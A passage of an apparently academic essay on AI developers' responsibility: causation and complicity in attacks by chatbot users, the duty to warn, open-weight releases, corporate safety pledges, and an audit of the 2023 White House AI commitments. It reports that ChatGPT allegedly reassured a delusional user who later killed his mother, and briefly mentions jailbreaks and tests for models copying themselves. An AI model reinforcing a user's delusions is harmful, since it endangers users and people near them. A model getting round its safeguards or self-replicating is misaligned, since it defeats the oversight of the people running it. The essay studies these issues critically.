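But the rule covers only acts that are free and informed. Florida's complaint describes Stein-Erik Soelberg, who suspected his 83-year-old mother of poisoning him. ChatGPT allegedly told him he wasn't crazy, and he later killed her and himself. If that is what happened, he acted on a delusion that ChatGPT had strengthened, so his act was not informed and OpenAI can't rely on it to break the chain of causation. Hart and Honoré treated persuasion separately, because someone who talks another person into a crime shares responsibility for it even though the other person acts freely. A chatbot that urges a user on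 is therefore a worse problem for its developer than one that only answers questions.

A further exception covers people whose job was to prevent the intervention. In the 1948 English case *Stansbie v Troman*, a decorator working alone in a house went out for wallpaper and left the door unlocked, though the owner had asked him to lock it. A thief entered and stole her jewellery. The thief acted freely, but the court held the decorator liable because the purpose of locking the door was to keep thieves out. Likewise, if OpenAI had a duty to protect strangers from its users, it cannot excuse a failure to do so by saying that a user did the harm.

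### Helping without sharing the aim

Someone can also be to blame for a crime he did not cause. A man who keeps watch during a burglary is an accomplice even if nobody comes and the burglars never needed him. Christopher Kutz, in *Complicity* (2000), explains this by what he calls participatory intention. In his view, I am accountable for the wrong others do when I intentionally take part in it, whether or not I make a difference. One of his examples is the bombing of Dresden in 1945. So many aircraft took part that any one crew could say the city would have burned without it, yet each crew meant to help destroy the city.

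OpenAI had no such intention, since it did not want anyone shot and did not see itself as acting together with the gunmen. So on Kutz's principle it is not complicit in either attack. Taken alone, though, this principle seems too lenient towards people who don't care. A garage owner who sells petrol to a customer who has just said he will burn down his neighbour's house would not be complicit, as long as the owner only wanted the money.

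Chiara Lepora and Robert Goodin's account of complicity in *On Complicity and Compromise* (2013) covers the garage owner. A person can be complicit by contributing to a wrong she knew about, or should have known about, even if she didn't want it to happen. How much blame she deserves depends on how bad the wrong was, how freely she acted, what she knew, and how central her contribution was. Sharing the wrongdoer's purpose makes her complicity worse but isn't necessary for it. They discuss the aid workers who fed refugees after the Rwandan genocide in camps the killers controlled. The workers knew they were also helping the killers, but leaving would have meant abandoning everyone else. Lepora and Goodin think complicity always counts against an action but can be outweighed by a large enough good.

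### A search engine, a gun maker and a chatbot

A search engine scores low on nearly all these factors. It has no wish for violence, and it directs people to pages that others wrote and that would exist without it. The company may store a user's searches, but it can infer little from separate queries about why he made them. If the engine put a page of instructions for murder at the top of its results, we would blame the company for failing to remove it, though we would blame the page's author much more.

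A gun maker's contribution is far more central, because a shooter can't do without a gun. The maker also knows that criminals will use some of its guns, but it knows this as a statistic, as a car maker knows about crashes, and it rarely meets the buyer. The US Supreme Court relied on a similar distinction in 2025, when it threw out Mexico's lawsuit against American gun makers. It found that Mexico hadn't plausibly shown that the makers helped dealers to sell guns illegally, even if they knew that some dealers did. The ruling settled only what the law of aiding and abetting requires. Morally, a maker that knows which dealers supply criminals and keeps supplying them is much closer to the garage owner.

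The garage owner is most like a gun dealer who hears a customer talk about killing people and sells him a gun anyway. A chatbot mostly supplies information, as the search engine does, but someone planning an attack may explain himself to it at length, as the customer did to the dealer. It also writes its answer for him in particular. His questions may be alarming together even if each is harmless alone. Anyone might ask when a building is busy, but few people ask that after asking how much publicity a shooting gets.

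The case against OpenAI is that it was negligent in not building a model that could connect questions like those the gunman in Tallahassee asked and stop answering. That charge is plausible if OpenAI tested its model mostly on single questions. Nothing made public so far shows that any employee read the gunman's chats before the attack, and a company does not know something merely because it is stored on its computers. His gun mattered far more than anything ChatGPT told him, and if he could easily have found the same facts elsewhere, ChatGPT's contribution was small.

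This kind of failure becomes harder to excuse as time passes. Florida cites an article that Follman published in May 2026, more than a year after the shooting, about the advice ChatGPT gave him when he pretended to be planning one. Reporters can try many times and publish the worst result, so the article does not show how often ChatGPT gives such advice. But by then OpenAI had every reason to run the same test itself.

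OpenAI's knowledge of the danger is much clearer in the Tumbler Ridge case, at least if the province is right, but OpenAI gained it after the conversations it flagged. By banning the account, OpenAI stopped contributing through it. Someone could still accuse OpenAI of knowing about a danger and leaving others exposed to it, but they could make that accusation even if ChatGPT had refused every question.

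### Whether seeing a threat creates a duty to warn

In 1969 Prosenjit Poddar, a student at Berkeley, told a university psychologist that he intended to kill a young woman. The psychologist told the campus police, who questioned Poddar and let him go. Nobody warned the woman, Tatiana Tarasoff, and two months later he killed her. In *Tarasoff v. Regents of the University of California* (1976), California's Supreme Court ruled that a therapist who knows, or should know, that a patient is a serious danger to someone must take reasonable care to protect that person. This may mean warning the victim, telling the police or taking other steps.

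The court based the duty on the special relationship between therapist and patient. OpenAI has no such relationship with its users. It has not examined them, cannot call them in for another appointment, and often does not know who or where they are. Users also write fiction, make dark jokes and research crimes for good reasons. But a moral duty can exist without a special relationship. If a passenger on a bus hears someone plan a murder in earnest, she ought to call the police, because calling is easy and may save a life. OpenAI is better placed than she is, since it can reread the conversation, consult experts and take a day to decide.

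Privacy is the main reason for caution. William Clark, one of the dissenting judges in *Tarasoff*, feared that patients who could not count on secrecy would avoid treatment or hide their violent thoughts, and that more people would die. A 2014 comparison of American states by the economist Griffin Edwards offers some evidence for this. He found that laws requiring therapists to warn were associated with a rise of about 5% in homicides, though this is one statistical study and states differ in many ways. People also confide in chatbots because no one seems to be listening, and in some countries a report to the police could endanger a dissident.

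False alarms are another problem, which gets worse with scale. Suppose 90 of ChatGPT's 900 million weekly users are planning an attack, and an automatic system catches 90% of them while wrongly flagging one in 10,000 of everyone else. It would flag 81 attackers and about 90,000 innocent people, or more than 1,100 false alarms for each attacker. A company that reported them all to the police would make the real threats very hard to find and send armed officers to thousands of innocent people, such as novelists and unhappy teenagers.

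If trained staff then read the flagged conversations, dismissed 99% of the false alarms and kept all the real ones, about 900 innocent people would remain alongside the 81 attackers, or 11 for each attacker. The police could look into that many cases, though the harm to the 900 would still matter. These figures are invented, and real reviewers would miss some attackers, but the example shows that the problem of scale is mainly an objection to automatic reporting. The objection is much weaker once people have examined a case and think the police should know, as OpenAI's safety staff allegedly did in June 2025.

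Banning a user is not a substitute for reporting them. A ban answers the charge of complicity by keeping the company's product out of whatever the user does next, but it doesn't make the user less dangerous, and the company can no longer see what they are planning. Van Rootselaar opened another account after being banned. A company that bans someone because it fears violence, but tells no one, should therefore at least decide and record why.

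Reporting a threat to the police also doesn't always prevent the violence. The psychologist in the Tarasoff case called the police, and Tarasoff was killed anyway. So even if OpenAI was wrong not to report Van Rootselaar, we can't be confident that the eight people she killed would be alive if it had. This limits how much of the harm we can attribute to OpenAI, but it doesn't change whether OpenAI should have reported her.

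A duty to warn might tempt companies to stop monitoring conversations, since a company that doesn't read them would never have anything to report. The duty therefore has to include a reasonable effort to look for signs of planned violence. How much effort is reasonable depends on what the company can learn without treating all its users as suspects.

### When the developer publishes the weights

A developer can ban an attacker or warn others about him only if it can see his conversations with the model. If it has published the model's weights, he can run the model on his own computer, where the developer can't see what he asks or cut off his access.

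This reduces the developer's responsibility in one way. Nobody has a duty to do the impossible, so a developer can't be at fault for failing to report a conversation it couldn't see. Other people may also have acted in between, for example by removing the model's safeguards and sharing the altered copy. But on Hart and Honoré's account, they break the chain of causation only if they intend the harm, and most people who alter models don't.

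But the developer chose to give up its control, so its responsibility rests on the decision to release the model, just as a drunk driver's rests on the decision to drink. When it made that decision, it owed strangers a serious attempt to work out what people would do with the model once they had removed its safeguards.

How wrong it is to publish a model depends largely on how central its help could be to an attack. For a shooting, the model probably adds little to what an attacker can already find, and publishing it mainly removes the chance that somebody notices him. If a model could guide a novice through making a weapon that kills thousands, its help might be essential, and publishing it would be much worse than selling a gun to a stranger. Before publishing a model, a developer can test for such abilities, keep dangerous material out of the training data, or offer the model only over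 the internet for some months to see what people try to do with it.

Developers often reply that similar weights are already public, so one more release makes no difference. If true, this is a fair point about centrality. But every developer can say it about the others, as every bomber crew over Dresden could, and together they may make available something that none would have released alone. The company that publishes the most capable model also cannot make this reply, because nobody else has yet released its equal.

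Publishing weights also does a great deal of good. Researchers can study the model, small firms can build on it without depending on a large one, and people with shameful or politically dangerous secrets can discuss them without anyone else reading the conversation. But a developer can't give a dissident that privacy without also giving it to a gunman. Like the aid workers in the camps, a developer may be justified in helping many people even though it knows it will also help a few killers. Before the release, it has to be able to say roughly how much harm it expects and why the good is worth it.

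A developer still has some duties after publishing a model's weights. If it learns that the model readily helps people plan attacks, it can stop distributing the model, tell the sites that host copies, warn the businesses that use it, and hold back the weights of its next model.

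## How a company can bind itself by a promise

Suppose an AI company writes on its website, "We will not release a model that fails test T", where T measures whether a model can help a novice make a biological weapon. Two years later its best model fails T, and the company releases it anyway. Even if nobody gets hurt, the company seems to have committed a wrong that a competitor that never mentioned T has not. To explain that wrong, we need to explain why promises bind anyone, and then ask whether that explanation applies to companies.

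David Hume found it puzzling that a promise could create a duty. In a passage of his *Treatise* (1739–40) that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Promises* (2008) quotes, he compared promising to transubstantiation, because in both, a form of words spoken with a certain intention is supposed to change something's nature. Most later theories trace the duty to a social convention, to the expectations a promise creates, or to people's power to give others a say over what they do.

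### Promising as a convention

Hume's own solution was that people invented promising because it is useful. In his example, your corn is ripe today and mine will be ripe tomorrow. We would both gain if I helped you today and you helped me tomorrow, but I won't help if I can't trust you. A promise solves this because anyone who breaks one loses the trust of others. People start keeping promises out of self-interest, and in time they morally disapprove of those who don't.

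John Rawls gave the duty a different basis in *A Theory of Justice* (1971). He thought of promising as a practice with rules, like a game. The main rule is that someone who says "I promise to do X" in the right circumstances must do X unless an excuse applies. According to Rawls, we have to follow the rules of a practice if it is just and we have willingly accepted its benefits. Someone who breaks a promise free-rides on trust that other people maintain by keeping their own.

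This extends to companies quite easily. They borrow money, hire staff and sell goods on credit, so they benefit from the practice of promising at least as much as anyone else, and a company doesn't need feelings to make a promise. But Rawls's rule applies only in the right circumstances, and nobody has settled whether writing "we will" on a corporate blog counts. A company could plausibly deny that it had promised anything if it had written "safety is our priority", but less plausibly if it had named a test and said what would happen if a model failed.

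Rawls's theory has trouble explaining why breaking a promise wrongs the person you made it to in particular. If you promise to help a friend move house and then stay in bed, you have taken advantage of everyone who upholds the convention of promising, but your friend has a complaint that the others don't. The philosopher T. M. Scanlon raised this objection in 1990. Niko Kolodny and R. Jay Wallace replied in 2003 with a mixed theory, in which the convention explains why people can trust a promise and the betrayal of that trust explains why your friend in particular is wronged.

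### Expectation and reliance

Scanlon's own theory starts from the friend. He thinks we have a general duty not to manipulate people unfairly, and that one way of doing so is to give them an assurance and then let them down. His principle of fidelity has six conditions. If Ann promises Ben something, they are roughly these:

1. Ann intentionally and voluntarily leads Ben to expect that she will do it.
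2. She knows that he wants to be assured of this.
3. She aims to give him that assurance and has good reason to think she has succeeded.
4. Ben knows that she has these beliefs and intentions.
5. Ann intends him to know, and knows that he does.
6. Ben knows that she has this further knowledge and intention.

Ann must then do what she said, unless she has some special justification or Ben agrees that she need not.

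Ann can wrong Ben even if he loses nothing. On Judith Jarvis Thomson's stricter theory, a promise is an invitation to rely on someone, that is, to make plans around what they will do, and the promisee is wronged only if they suffer some loss.

Scanlon's example of a guilty secret suggests that Thomson's condition is too strict. Harold asks a friend not to tell his new colleagues about an embarrassing incident, and she agrees. Her agreement will not change what he does, yet she would clearly wrong him by telling them. Shiffrin (2007), in *Promising, Intimate Relationships, and Conventionalism*, changes the example to challenge Scanlon's own view. Suppose Harold is so anxious that he is sure his friend will gossip, and tells her so. He then does not expect her to keep the secret, but her promise still seems to bind her.

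Scanlon's "Profligate Pal" example raises a similar problem. Pal has broken so many promises that when he borrows money and sincerely promises to repay it, the lender does not believe he will. Scanlon admits that it sounds odd to say Pal owes nothing, and suggests that Pal should repay out of gratitude. Shiffrin answers that the lender may have said explicitly that the money was not a gift. She adds that if people with bad records could not make binding promises, they would have no way to show that they had changed.

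This is a serious problem for an expectation theory of corporate pledges, because a company could escape its pledges by breaking enough of them. Once nobody believed what it wrote about test T, it would be free to release the model.

Scanlon's conditions are also easier to meet with some audiences than with others. A company official who gives a regulator an assurance in person can easily meet all six. When a company publishes an assurance on a web page that millions of people might read, it doesn't know who has seen it, and most readers don't know what the company knows about them. The company can still know that the public in general wants the assurance, and that may be enough.

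### Promising as a power

According to the remaining theories, people can take on obligations just by communicating that they are doing so, much as someone can give a plumber permission to enter her home by saying so. Joseph Raz calls this a normative power, an ability to change people's duties or rights by acts intended to change them. He thinks we have this power because it is valuable. If I can commit myself to others, they can cooperate with me in ways that would otherwise be too risky.

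David Owens thinks we often want authority over what others do for its own sake. If you promise me a lift home, I get the right to decide whether you drive me, and I may want that right even if I was already confident that you would.

Shiffrin emphasises close relationships. She imagines someone who wants to move to another city, but only if her friend comes too. The friend is inclined to go but has attractive alternatives. If neither could promise, she could only hope, keep arguing, or offer favours to tempt him, and any of these might sour the friendship. If he promises to go, he gives her the right to decide whether he goes, which ends the argument.

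A promise also changes which reasons a person should consider. *Promises and Conflicting Obligations* (Owens 2016) describes someone who has promised to go on holiday with a friend and then receives a more attractive invitation. A conscientious person would not weigh the new invitation at all, though she could consider a moderately serious injury. By the same reasoning, a company that has promised not to release models that fail test T should not weigh the sales it would lose, though it could consider evidence that T measures the wrong thing.

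Promises to people who have since died are a problem for this theory. A son who promised his dying father that he would look after the garden seems to owe him something, but the father can no longer insist on the promise or release his son from it. James Taylor has argued that theories like Owens's therefore can't explain such promises.

Raz noted that institutions would need a somewhat different justification for having the power to bind themselves by promising. Shiffrin's argument doesn't apply directly to companies, because they don't need promises to sustain friendships. But many people are in the position of her hopeful friend. A government deciding whether to regulate, or a town next to a laboratory, may lose much more than the company if the company changes its mind. Owens's argument applies more easily, since people have an obvious interest in having a say over whether a company exposes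 them to a dangerous model.

### Who speaks for the company

A company makes a promise only when someone with the authority to commit it does so. If an employee without that authority writes on social media that her company will never release a model that fails test T, she has predicted what the company will do or expressed a hope. In Peter French's account of corporate decisions, a company's rules determine which acts are its own. On that account, the clearest case of a company's promise is a pledge that the board approves and the company publishes.

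Outsiders seldom know the internal rules, though. If the chief executive announces the pledge on stage and the company lets the announcement stand, it can't later get out of the pledge by saying the board never voted. Similarly, under the legal rule of apparent authority, a firm that makes someone look like its representative generally has to honour the deals that person makes. The moral reason is much the same, since otherwise a company could benefit from its executives' promises and disown whichever ones became burdensome.

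A company may be able to promise even if it has no mind with which to intend anything. Owens describes promising as communicating an intention to take on an obligation, and a man who promises to repay a loan while secretly planning to flee has still promised. If his private reservation doesn't cancel his promise, a company's lack of a private mental life doesn't obviously cancel its promise. Rich (2016), in *The Moral Agency of Corporations and its Implications for Criminal Law Theory*, rejects the premise that a company has no such mind, arguing that a corporation can be a rational moral agent that exists separately from its members.

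On Scanlon's theory, a promisor does need aims and beliefs. Someone who doubts that companies are agents can attribute these to the directors who approved the pledge. But the promise would then be the directors' own, and the doubter would have to explain why it should bind their successors. This question matters for OpenAI's founding mission.

### Promises to the public

If the pledge about test T is a promise and the company breaks it, someone should be able to complain that the promise was made to them. A regulator or a customer that asked for the pledge is an obvious promisee. The general public is a harder case, because most people have never heard of T and so could not have agreed to the pledge.

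Stephen Darwall compares a promise to a gift, which you can't give to someone who refuses it. He requires only that the promisee accept the promise or at least not reject it, and few people would reject the company's pledge. Shiffrin doubts that acceptance is necessary, because a promisee who doesn't want someone in her moral debt is protected well enough if she can easily refuse the promise or waive it later. Hallie Liberto argues that acceptance can come after the obligation has begun, including in cases where nobody has yet specified who the promisee is. So a person who learns of the pledge only when the company breaks it may still have a claim.

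Alternatively, the pledge may be more like an oath than a promise. Kyle Fruh argues that oaths create obligations that aren't owed to any particular person. An official who swears to uphold the constitution does wrong by subverting it, and we can say so without deciding whom she promised. On this view, a company could be obliged to keep its pledge even if no member of the public has a personal claim against it.

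A pledge made to the public may also be unusually hard to end. A regulator can release a company from a promise made to the regulator, and each employee can give up her own claim, but nobody can easily waive a claim on behalf of everyone. An elected government may be best entitled to try. The company certainly cannot release itself. Thomas Hobbes pointed out that a person bound only to himself is not bound, because he can release himself whenever he likes.

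### The test T pledge under each theory

Even if the company spoke with proper authority and in terms that people would understand as a promise, the theories differ on whether it has to keep its word and to whom it would owe this.

| Theory | Nobody believed the pledge | People believed it but did nothing | Engineers took jobs because of it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Convention (Rawls) | Bound | Bound | Bound, but the engineers have no special claim |
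| Expectation (Scanlon) | Not bound by the pledge | Bound, if people wanted the assurance | Bound to the engineers as well |
| Reliance (Thomson) | Not bound by the pledge | Not bound by the pledge | Bound to the engineers |
| Power (Raz, Owens, Shiffrin) | Bound to those it addressed | Bound to those it addressed | Bound to the engineers only if it addressed them |

A company that knows its model could help someone make a biological weapon has strong reasons to hold it back, whether or not it promised to. The theories differ only on what the pledge adds to those reasons, so a company that isn't bound by its pledge isn't necessarily free to release the model.

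Whether the company has an obligation to its engineers may depend on how they learned of the pledge. An engineer might have turned down a higher salary elsewhere because a recruiter showed her the web page. On Scanlon's theory, the recruiter created an obligation to her by using the pledge to reassure her, even if the company wrote it for regulators. On the power theory, she has a claim if the recruiter was repeating the promise with the company's authority. If she merely came across a promise the company had made to a regulator, she is more like a woman who overhears her neighbour promise to sell his car to someone else and rents out her garage to the buyer. The woman may lose money if her neighbour changes his mind, but he did not promise her anything.

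Consent also works differently on a pure reliance theory. The engineers' agreement could be enough to let the company release the model, because they were the only people who had relied on the pledge. If they own shares, they might gain by agreeing. It seems wrong that a company's staff could cancel a safety pledge to the public in return for a higher share price.

The power theory gives the most believable answers about whether the company is bound, since under it a company does not benefit from being distrusted and the staff cannot sell the pledge. But reliance still affects what the company owes if it breaks its word. It owes the public an explanation, and it may also owe the engineer who gave up a better job enough notice and money to find another.

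### Keeping the power to revise

Most companies would add an escape clause to the pledge about T before publishing it. They might write that they will stop using T if experts develop a better test, or that they "may revise this policy at any time".

In a passage quoted in *Moral Diversity and Efficient Breach* (2019), Shiffrin argues that promises can include conditions, but not exceptions for a change of heart or a better offer, so nobody can solemnly promise to do something unless something better comes along. The legal scholar Barbara Fried replies that much of this argument's force comes from its wording, and that phrasing the same limits differently would remove most of Shiffrin's discomfort.

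Fried seems right about a contract that lets a customer cancel for a fee, because the customer has promised either to stay or to pay. A pledge that the company may revise at will doesn't commit it to any such alternative. If the company can delete the sentence about T and release the model the same day, Hobbes's point applies and the company has promised nothing about T.

A company that reserves the right to revise its pledge may still have promised something about how it will do so. If it pledged to announce any revision three months in advance and give its reasons, it is bound to do that. It could also promise not to weaken the test for a model that has already failed it. Such terms leave room to correct mistakes while giving outsiders time to object, and they are far better than an unrestricted right to revise. Whether rising competition should count as a reason for revision is a harder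 question, and Anthropic's pledge to pause raises it directly.

Experiments in *Moral Diversity and Efficient Breach* suggest that people are more willing to leave a contract when it gives them a right to leave. In one, 722 people imagined that they had contracted to sell concert tickets for $200 and then received an offer of $500. If they let the first buyer down, they would have to pay him $100 for a babysitter. On a scale from 1 (very unlikely) to 5 (very likely), they rated their likelihood of selling to the second buyer at 2.88 on average when the contract said nothing about leaving it, and at 3.29 when it gave them a "right to cancel" for the same $100. In another, 243 people considered walking away from a mortgage larger than the value of their house. With an ordinary mortgage, 35% said they were likely to walk away, compared with 53% when the contract described leaving as a right.

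These people were imagining their own contracts, and companies may behave differently. But the results suggest that people who have given themselves a way out are more willing to use it, so escape clauses are worth reading carefully.

### Friedman's objection

Many people in business would regard this discussion as naive. In their view, a corporate pledge is communication meant to reassure customers, attract recruits or discourage legislators from passing a law, and a sensible company keeps it only while it is useful.

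The economist Milton Friedman defended this attitude on moral grounds in a 1970 essay, *The Social Responsibility of Business Is to Increase Its Profits*. He argued that managers are employees of the shareholders and should run the company as the shareholders wish, which usually means making as much money as possible within the law and ethical custom, and that a manager who gives up profit for a social cause is spending other people's money without their consent. If holding back the model that failed T would cost a billion dollars, a follower of Friedman might say that the managers had no right to promise to do it. This argument gets some support from Hugo Grotius, the seventeenth-century jurist whom Owens discusses, who held that a promise can't extend beyond the power of the person who makes it.

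Managers routinely make promises that commit shareholders' money. They sign leases, guarantee products and agree with banks not to take on more debt. Shareholders can't have the company stop paying rent just because they have found a more profitable use for the money. They appointed people to act for them, and they are bound by the promises those people make within their authority. Giving away half the company might exceed a manager's authority, but deciding which products are safe enough to sell is well within it.

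The business ethicist Kenneth Goodpaster argued in 1991 that people can't give an agent a moral freedom they lack themselves. If the shareholders had run the company themselves and made the pledge, they would have had to keep it, so they can't escape it by hiring someone else to break it. Those who bought shares after the company published the pledge have even less reason to complain, since they could have read it first.

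Friedman also expected companies to compete without deception or fraud, so he could not defend a company that made the pledge while planning to ignore it. He called it "hypocritical window-dressing" when companies presented self-interested spending as social responsibility, though he did not ask executives to stop. His argument is stronger when a company pledged sincerely and later found that keeping the pledge would ruin it. Owens's account allows for this, because he thinks breaking a promise can be fully justified and still wrong the promisee. Managers might be right to save the company and still owe the public an apology and whatever repair is possible.

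The law doesn't rule out keeping such a pledge. As *Moral Diversity and Efficient Breach* notes, the US Supreme Court observed in 2014 that modern corporate law does not require companies to put profit above everything else.

Some legal scholars defend a subtler version of the view that pledges are strategy. They argue that when large firms sign a contract, both sides understand it as a promise to perform or pay, so a firm that breaks the contract and pays compensation has kept its word. *Moral Diversity and Efficient Breach* finds this plausible but says that the evidence is sparse, and that firms in some industries tend to keep contracts even when breaking them would be profitable. The argument would not help our company anyway, because the pledge about T specifies no payment and no recipient. If the company releases the model, it has neither performed nor paid.

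### Whether people excuse companies that break their word

If most people already treat companies' promises as business statements, a company might say that it never led anyone to expect more. Uriel Haran (2013), in *A person-organization discontinuity in contract perception*, found some support for this. Participants associated a contract more strongly with a promise when an individual had made the contract than when an organisation had. They saw an individual's breach as a moral transgression, but the same breach by an organisation more as a legitimate business decision. The difference disappeared when the contract described its obligations as promises.

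Later experiments on a wider range of misdeeds point the other way. Jago and Pfeffer (2018), in *Organizations Appear More Unethical than Individuals*, asked 735 adults in six countries to judge ten acts, such as breaking import laws or carelessly polluting a stream. Some participants read that individuals had committed the acts, and others read that businesses had. On a five-point scale, participants rated businesses as more unethical (3.92) than individuals (3.72). The gap was larger among 129 American students (3.80 for businesses and 3.45 for individuals).

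Two of Jago and Pfeffer's other experiments included a broken promise of the kind Haran studied, in which a person or a business backed out of a contract to renovate someone's home. In the first, 200 Americans rated five misdeeds and again judged businesses more harshly overall, by 5.78 to 5.51 on a seven-point scale, with a similar pattern for all five. When Jago and Pfeffer repeated the experiment with another 200 people, the overall gap remained, but the gap for the renovation contract alone was small enough to be due to chance. So they did not find the leniency towards companies that Haran had found, and they found only weak evidence that people judge companies more harshly than individuals for breaking contracts.

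They think people judge companies harshly partly because they assume companies do more harm. In a further experiment, people read about a company or a man using a pesticide that gave nearby residents allergic reactions. They judged the company more harshly, rating its conduct at 5.30 and the man's at 3.66. When people read that only two residents had been affected, the ratings were 4.36 and 3.86, and the difference was no longer statistically significant. A company that breaks a safety pledge might face more anger than one that breaks an ordinary contract, since people can easily imagine many victims.

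It may also matter whether the wrong was deliberate. *Formal and Social Enforcement in Response to Individual Versus Corporate Transgressions* (Haran, Teichman and Feldman, 2016) reports three studies in which people judged individuals more severely for intentional harms and companies more severely for negligent ones. This fits Haran's earlier result, since breaking a contract is usually deliberate, but it doesn't explain why people were no more lenient toward the business that deliberately abandoned a renovation.

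The attitudes of people inside a company also matter, because those people have to keep its pledge. Belmi and Pfeffer ran five experiments for *How "Organization" Can Weaken the Norm of Reciprocity* and found that people felt less obliged to return a favour in an organisational setting than in a personal one. An employee who would never let down a friend may feel little discomfort about dropping a commitment that her employer made before she arrived.

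Findings like these bear on what a company's pledge leads people to expect, which is central to Scanlon's theory. They also matter to the power theory, because words communicate an intention to be bound only if people understand them that way. If everyone took "we will not release" to mean "we do not currently plan to release", the company would not have made a promise.

People can understand that someone has made a promise and still expect them to break it. Voters often expect this of politicians without concluding that election promises mean nothing. Being lenient about a breach doesn't show that no obligation existed either, since people may have become used to bad behaviour. A safety pledge also differs from a contract, because the other party to a broken contract can usually claim compensation, while the public may get nothing when a company breaks its pledge.

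Haran's result about wording gives companies a practical way to avoid misunderstanding. A company that wants the public to hold it to the pledge about T can write "we promise", and one that means only to describe its current plans can say so.

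## The commitments made to the White House in 2023

On 21 July 2023, President Joe Biden hosted seven AI companies at the White House, where they announced eight commitments on safety, security and public trust. The White House's *Voluntary Commitments from Leading Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023) lists the seven as Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. Adobe, Cohere, IBM, Nvidia, Palantir, Salesforce, Scale AI and Stability AI joined that September, and Apple followed in July 2024.

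The imaginary pledge about test T specified one test and what would happen if a model failed it. Some of the real commitments are nearly as exact, but others are very vague, and the administration that received them left office in January 2025, so it is often unclear whether a company has broken a commitment and who could complain if it had.

### What the companies undertook

In short, the companies undertook to:

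1. test their models for dangers, using outside experts as well as their own staff
2. share information about risks with one another and with governments
3. protect unreleased model weights from hackers and disloyal employees
4. reward outsiders who report flaws
5. help people tell when sound or images come from AI
6. publish reports on what their models can and cannot do
7. give priority to research on risks to society, such as discrimination
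8. develop AI that helps with problems such as cancer and climate change.

The full text, the White House's *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* (2023), contains no penalties. It calls the commitments voluntary and "only a first step" towards binding rules. When the second group of companies joined, the White House's *Biden-Harris Administration Secures Voluntary Commitments from Eight Additional Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023) described the commitments as a "bridge to government action". Some of them call for outside oversight, but AP's *White House sets AI safeguard agreements with Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft* (2023) pointed out on the day of the announcement that nobody had specified who would audit the companies or hold them to account.

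The companies "intend" the commitments to last until regulations on substantially the same issues come into force. "Intend" is weaker than "promise", but the companies use it only for how long the commitments last. Elsewhere they "commit", "agree" and "pledge". Someone who agrees to look after a neighbour's dog, and says she intends to do so until he gets home, still can't abandon the dog on the second day.

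Biden's officials were also preparing an executive order and hoping for legislation, so the companies had reason to please them. This does not cancel the commitments, because proposing laws is a legitimate part of a government's job, unlike the threats of violence that would make a promise void.

Where the July commitments mention particular models, they apply only to those more powerful overall than "the current industry frontier", which then included GPT-4 and Claude 2. If "current" means July 2023, the commitments cover nearly every leading model since, but if the frontier moves, a company that always releases the second-best model never has to publish a report. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang et al., 2025) notes that the September version instead compared each new model with the same company's best existing one, which removes this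 loophole.

### A precise commitment and a vague one

The sixth commitment is fairly precise. The companies "commit to publish reports for all new significant model public releases within scope". The reports should include the safety evaluations, the model's important limitations, its effects on society and the results of adversarial testing, in which testers try to make the model misbehave. A company breaks this commitment if it releases a major new model and never publishes a report, or if it publishes one without the safety evaluations, though it may withhold details that would be irresponsible to publish. A company can still deny that a release was "significant", and the text sets no deadline, but anyone can check whether a report has been published.

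In the seventh commitment, the companies "commit generally to empowering trust and safety teams", advancing privacy and protecting children. A company that dissolved its safety team and put nothing in its place would surely break it. It is much harder to say whether a company would break it by halving the team but giving the remaining members a veto over launches.

A vague promise is still a promise. The eighteenth-century philosopher William Paley described a conqueror, Temures, who promised a garrison that he would shed no blood if it surrendered, and then buried the soldiers alive. Paley concluded that a person who makes a promise must keep it in the sense he believed the other party understood it. By that rule, a company can't satisfy the commitment to protect children by donating to a children's charity, because it knew that nobody at the White House understood the words that way.

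Paley's rule also helps interpret the fourth commitment, which covers bug bounties, or payments to outsiders who find flaws. A year after the announcement, the researcher Zach Stein-Perlman said in Transformer's *AI companies are falling short on their promises to the White House* that the wording was so loose that a programme could exclude many problems with models and still arguably comply. Google, Microsoft and Meta's programmes excluded jailbreaks, which are ways of talking a model out of its safeguards. But the companies had given "unsafe behaviors" as their example of a weakness worth reporting, so they can hardly have thought that the White House expected them to exclude them.

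The same article reported that Microsoft and Meta did not appear to test whether their models could copy themselves. This may have been a clearer breach, because the companies had promised to give the question significant attention. Meta replied that it tested for the ability to hack autonomously, which could be a step towards self-copying.

In *Putting New AI Lab Commitments in Context* (2023), Ee and O'Brien observed that the companies did not explain how test results would affect the decision to release a model. A company could therefore find that its model was dangerous, report this accurately and release the model anyway without breaking its commitments. It would deserve blame for the harm it knew it was risking, but not for breaking a promise.

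### An audit of 16 companies

Wang and colleagues turned the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no questions, each based on words from the text. One is whether a company gives access to model weights only to staff whose jobs require it. Two of the researchers separately scored each of the 16 companies on every question, using only material the companies had published by 31 December 2024. A company got a point only if this material showed that it had done what the question described. The two researchers agreed on 363 of the 480 scores, or about 76%, and all four researchers settled the rest together. They attributed much of the disagreement to ambiguous wording in the commitments.

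OpenAI scored highest with 83%, followed by Anthropic (80%), Google (77%) and Microsoft (73%). Apple, which had signed only five months before the cut-off, scored lowest with 13%. The mean was 52% according to the abstract of Wang and colleagues' paper in the conference proceedings, and 53% according to the paper's results.

The companies did worst at securing model weights. Wang and colleagues report in their abstract that the mean score was 17% and that 11 of the 16 companies scored zero. In their results, however, the mean is 23%, and their score sheet gives full marks to Palantir, a data-analysis company they elsewhere list among the eleven. Palantir's score explains the whole difference between the two means, so either ten or eleven companies scored zero. OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft each scored 67%.

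A zero means only that the researchers found no adequate published evidence. The companies promised to protect their model weights but not to publish how they do so, and a company that scored zero may still protect them. Some signatories also develop few models of their own and so have little to protect. Scores can also be too high. The mean for marking AI-generated sound and images was 92%, partly because companies with no models that generate them got the points automatically.

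Publishing nothing counts against a company much more under the sixth commitment, because that commitment was a promise to publish. Only Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI received the point for reporting safety evaluations. Each of the other eleven either broke that commitment, had no model within its scope, or published something that the researchers missed or found inadequate.

Silence about the other commitments also deserves some criticism. For each of the three questions about weights, at least one company had published enough to earn the point, so companies can evidently disclose something without helping thieves. A company that disclosed nothing may have kept its commitments, but it gave the public no reason to believe that it had. The companies had said they wanted to earn the public's trust, so they had a reason to offer proof.

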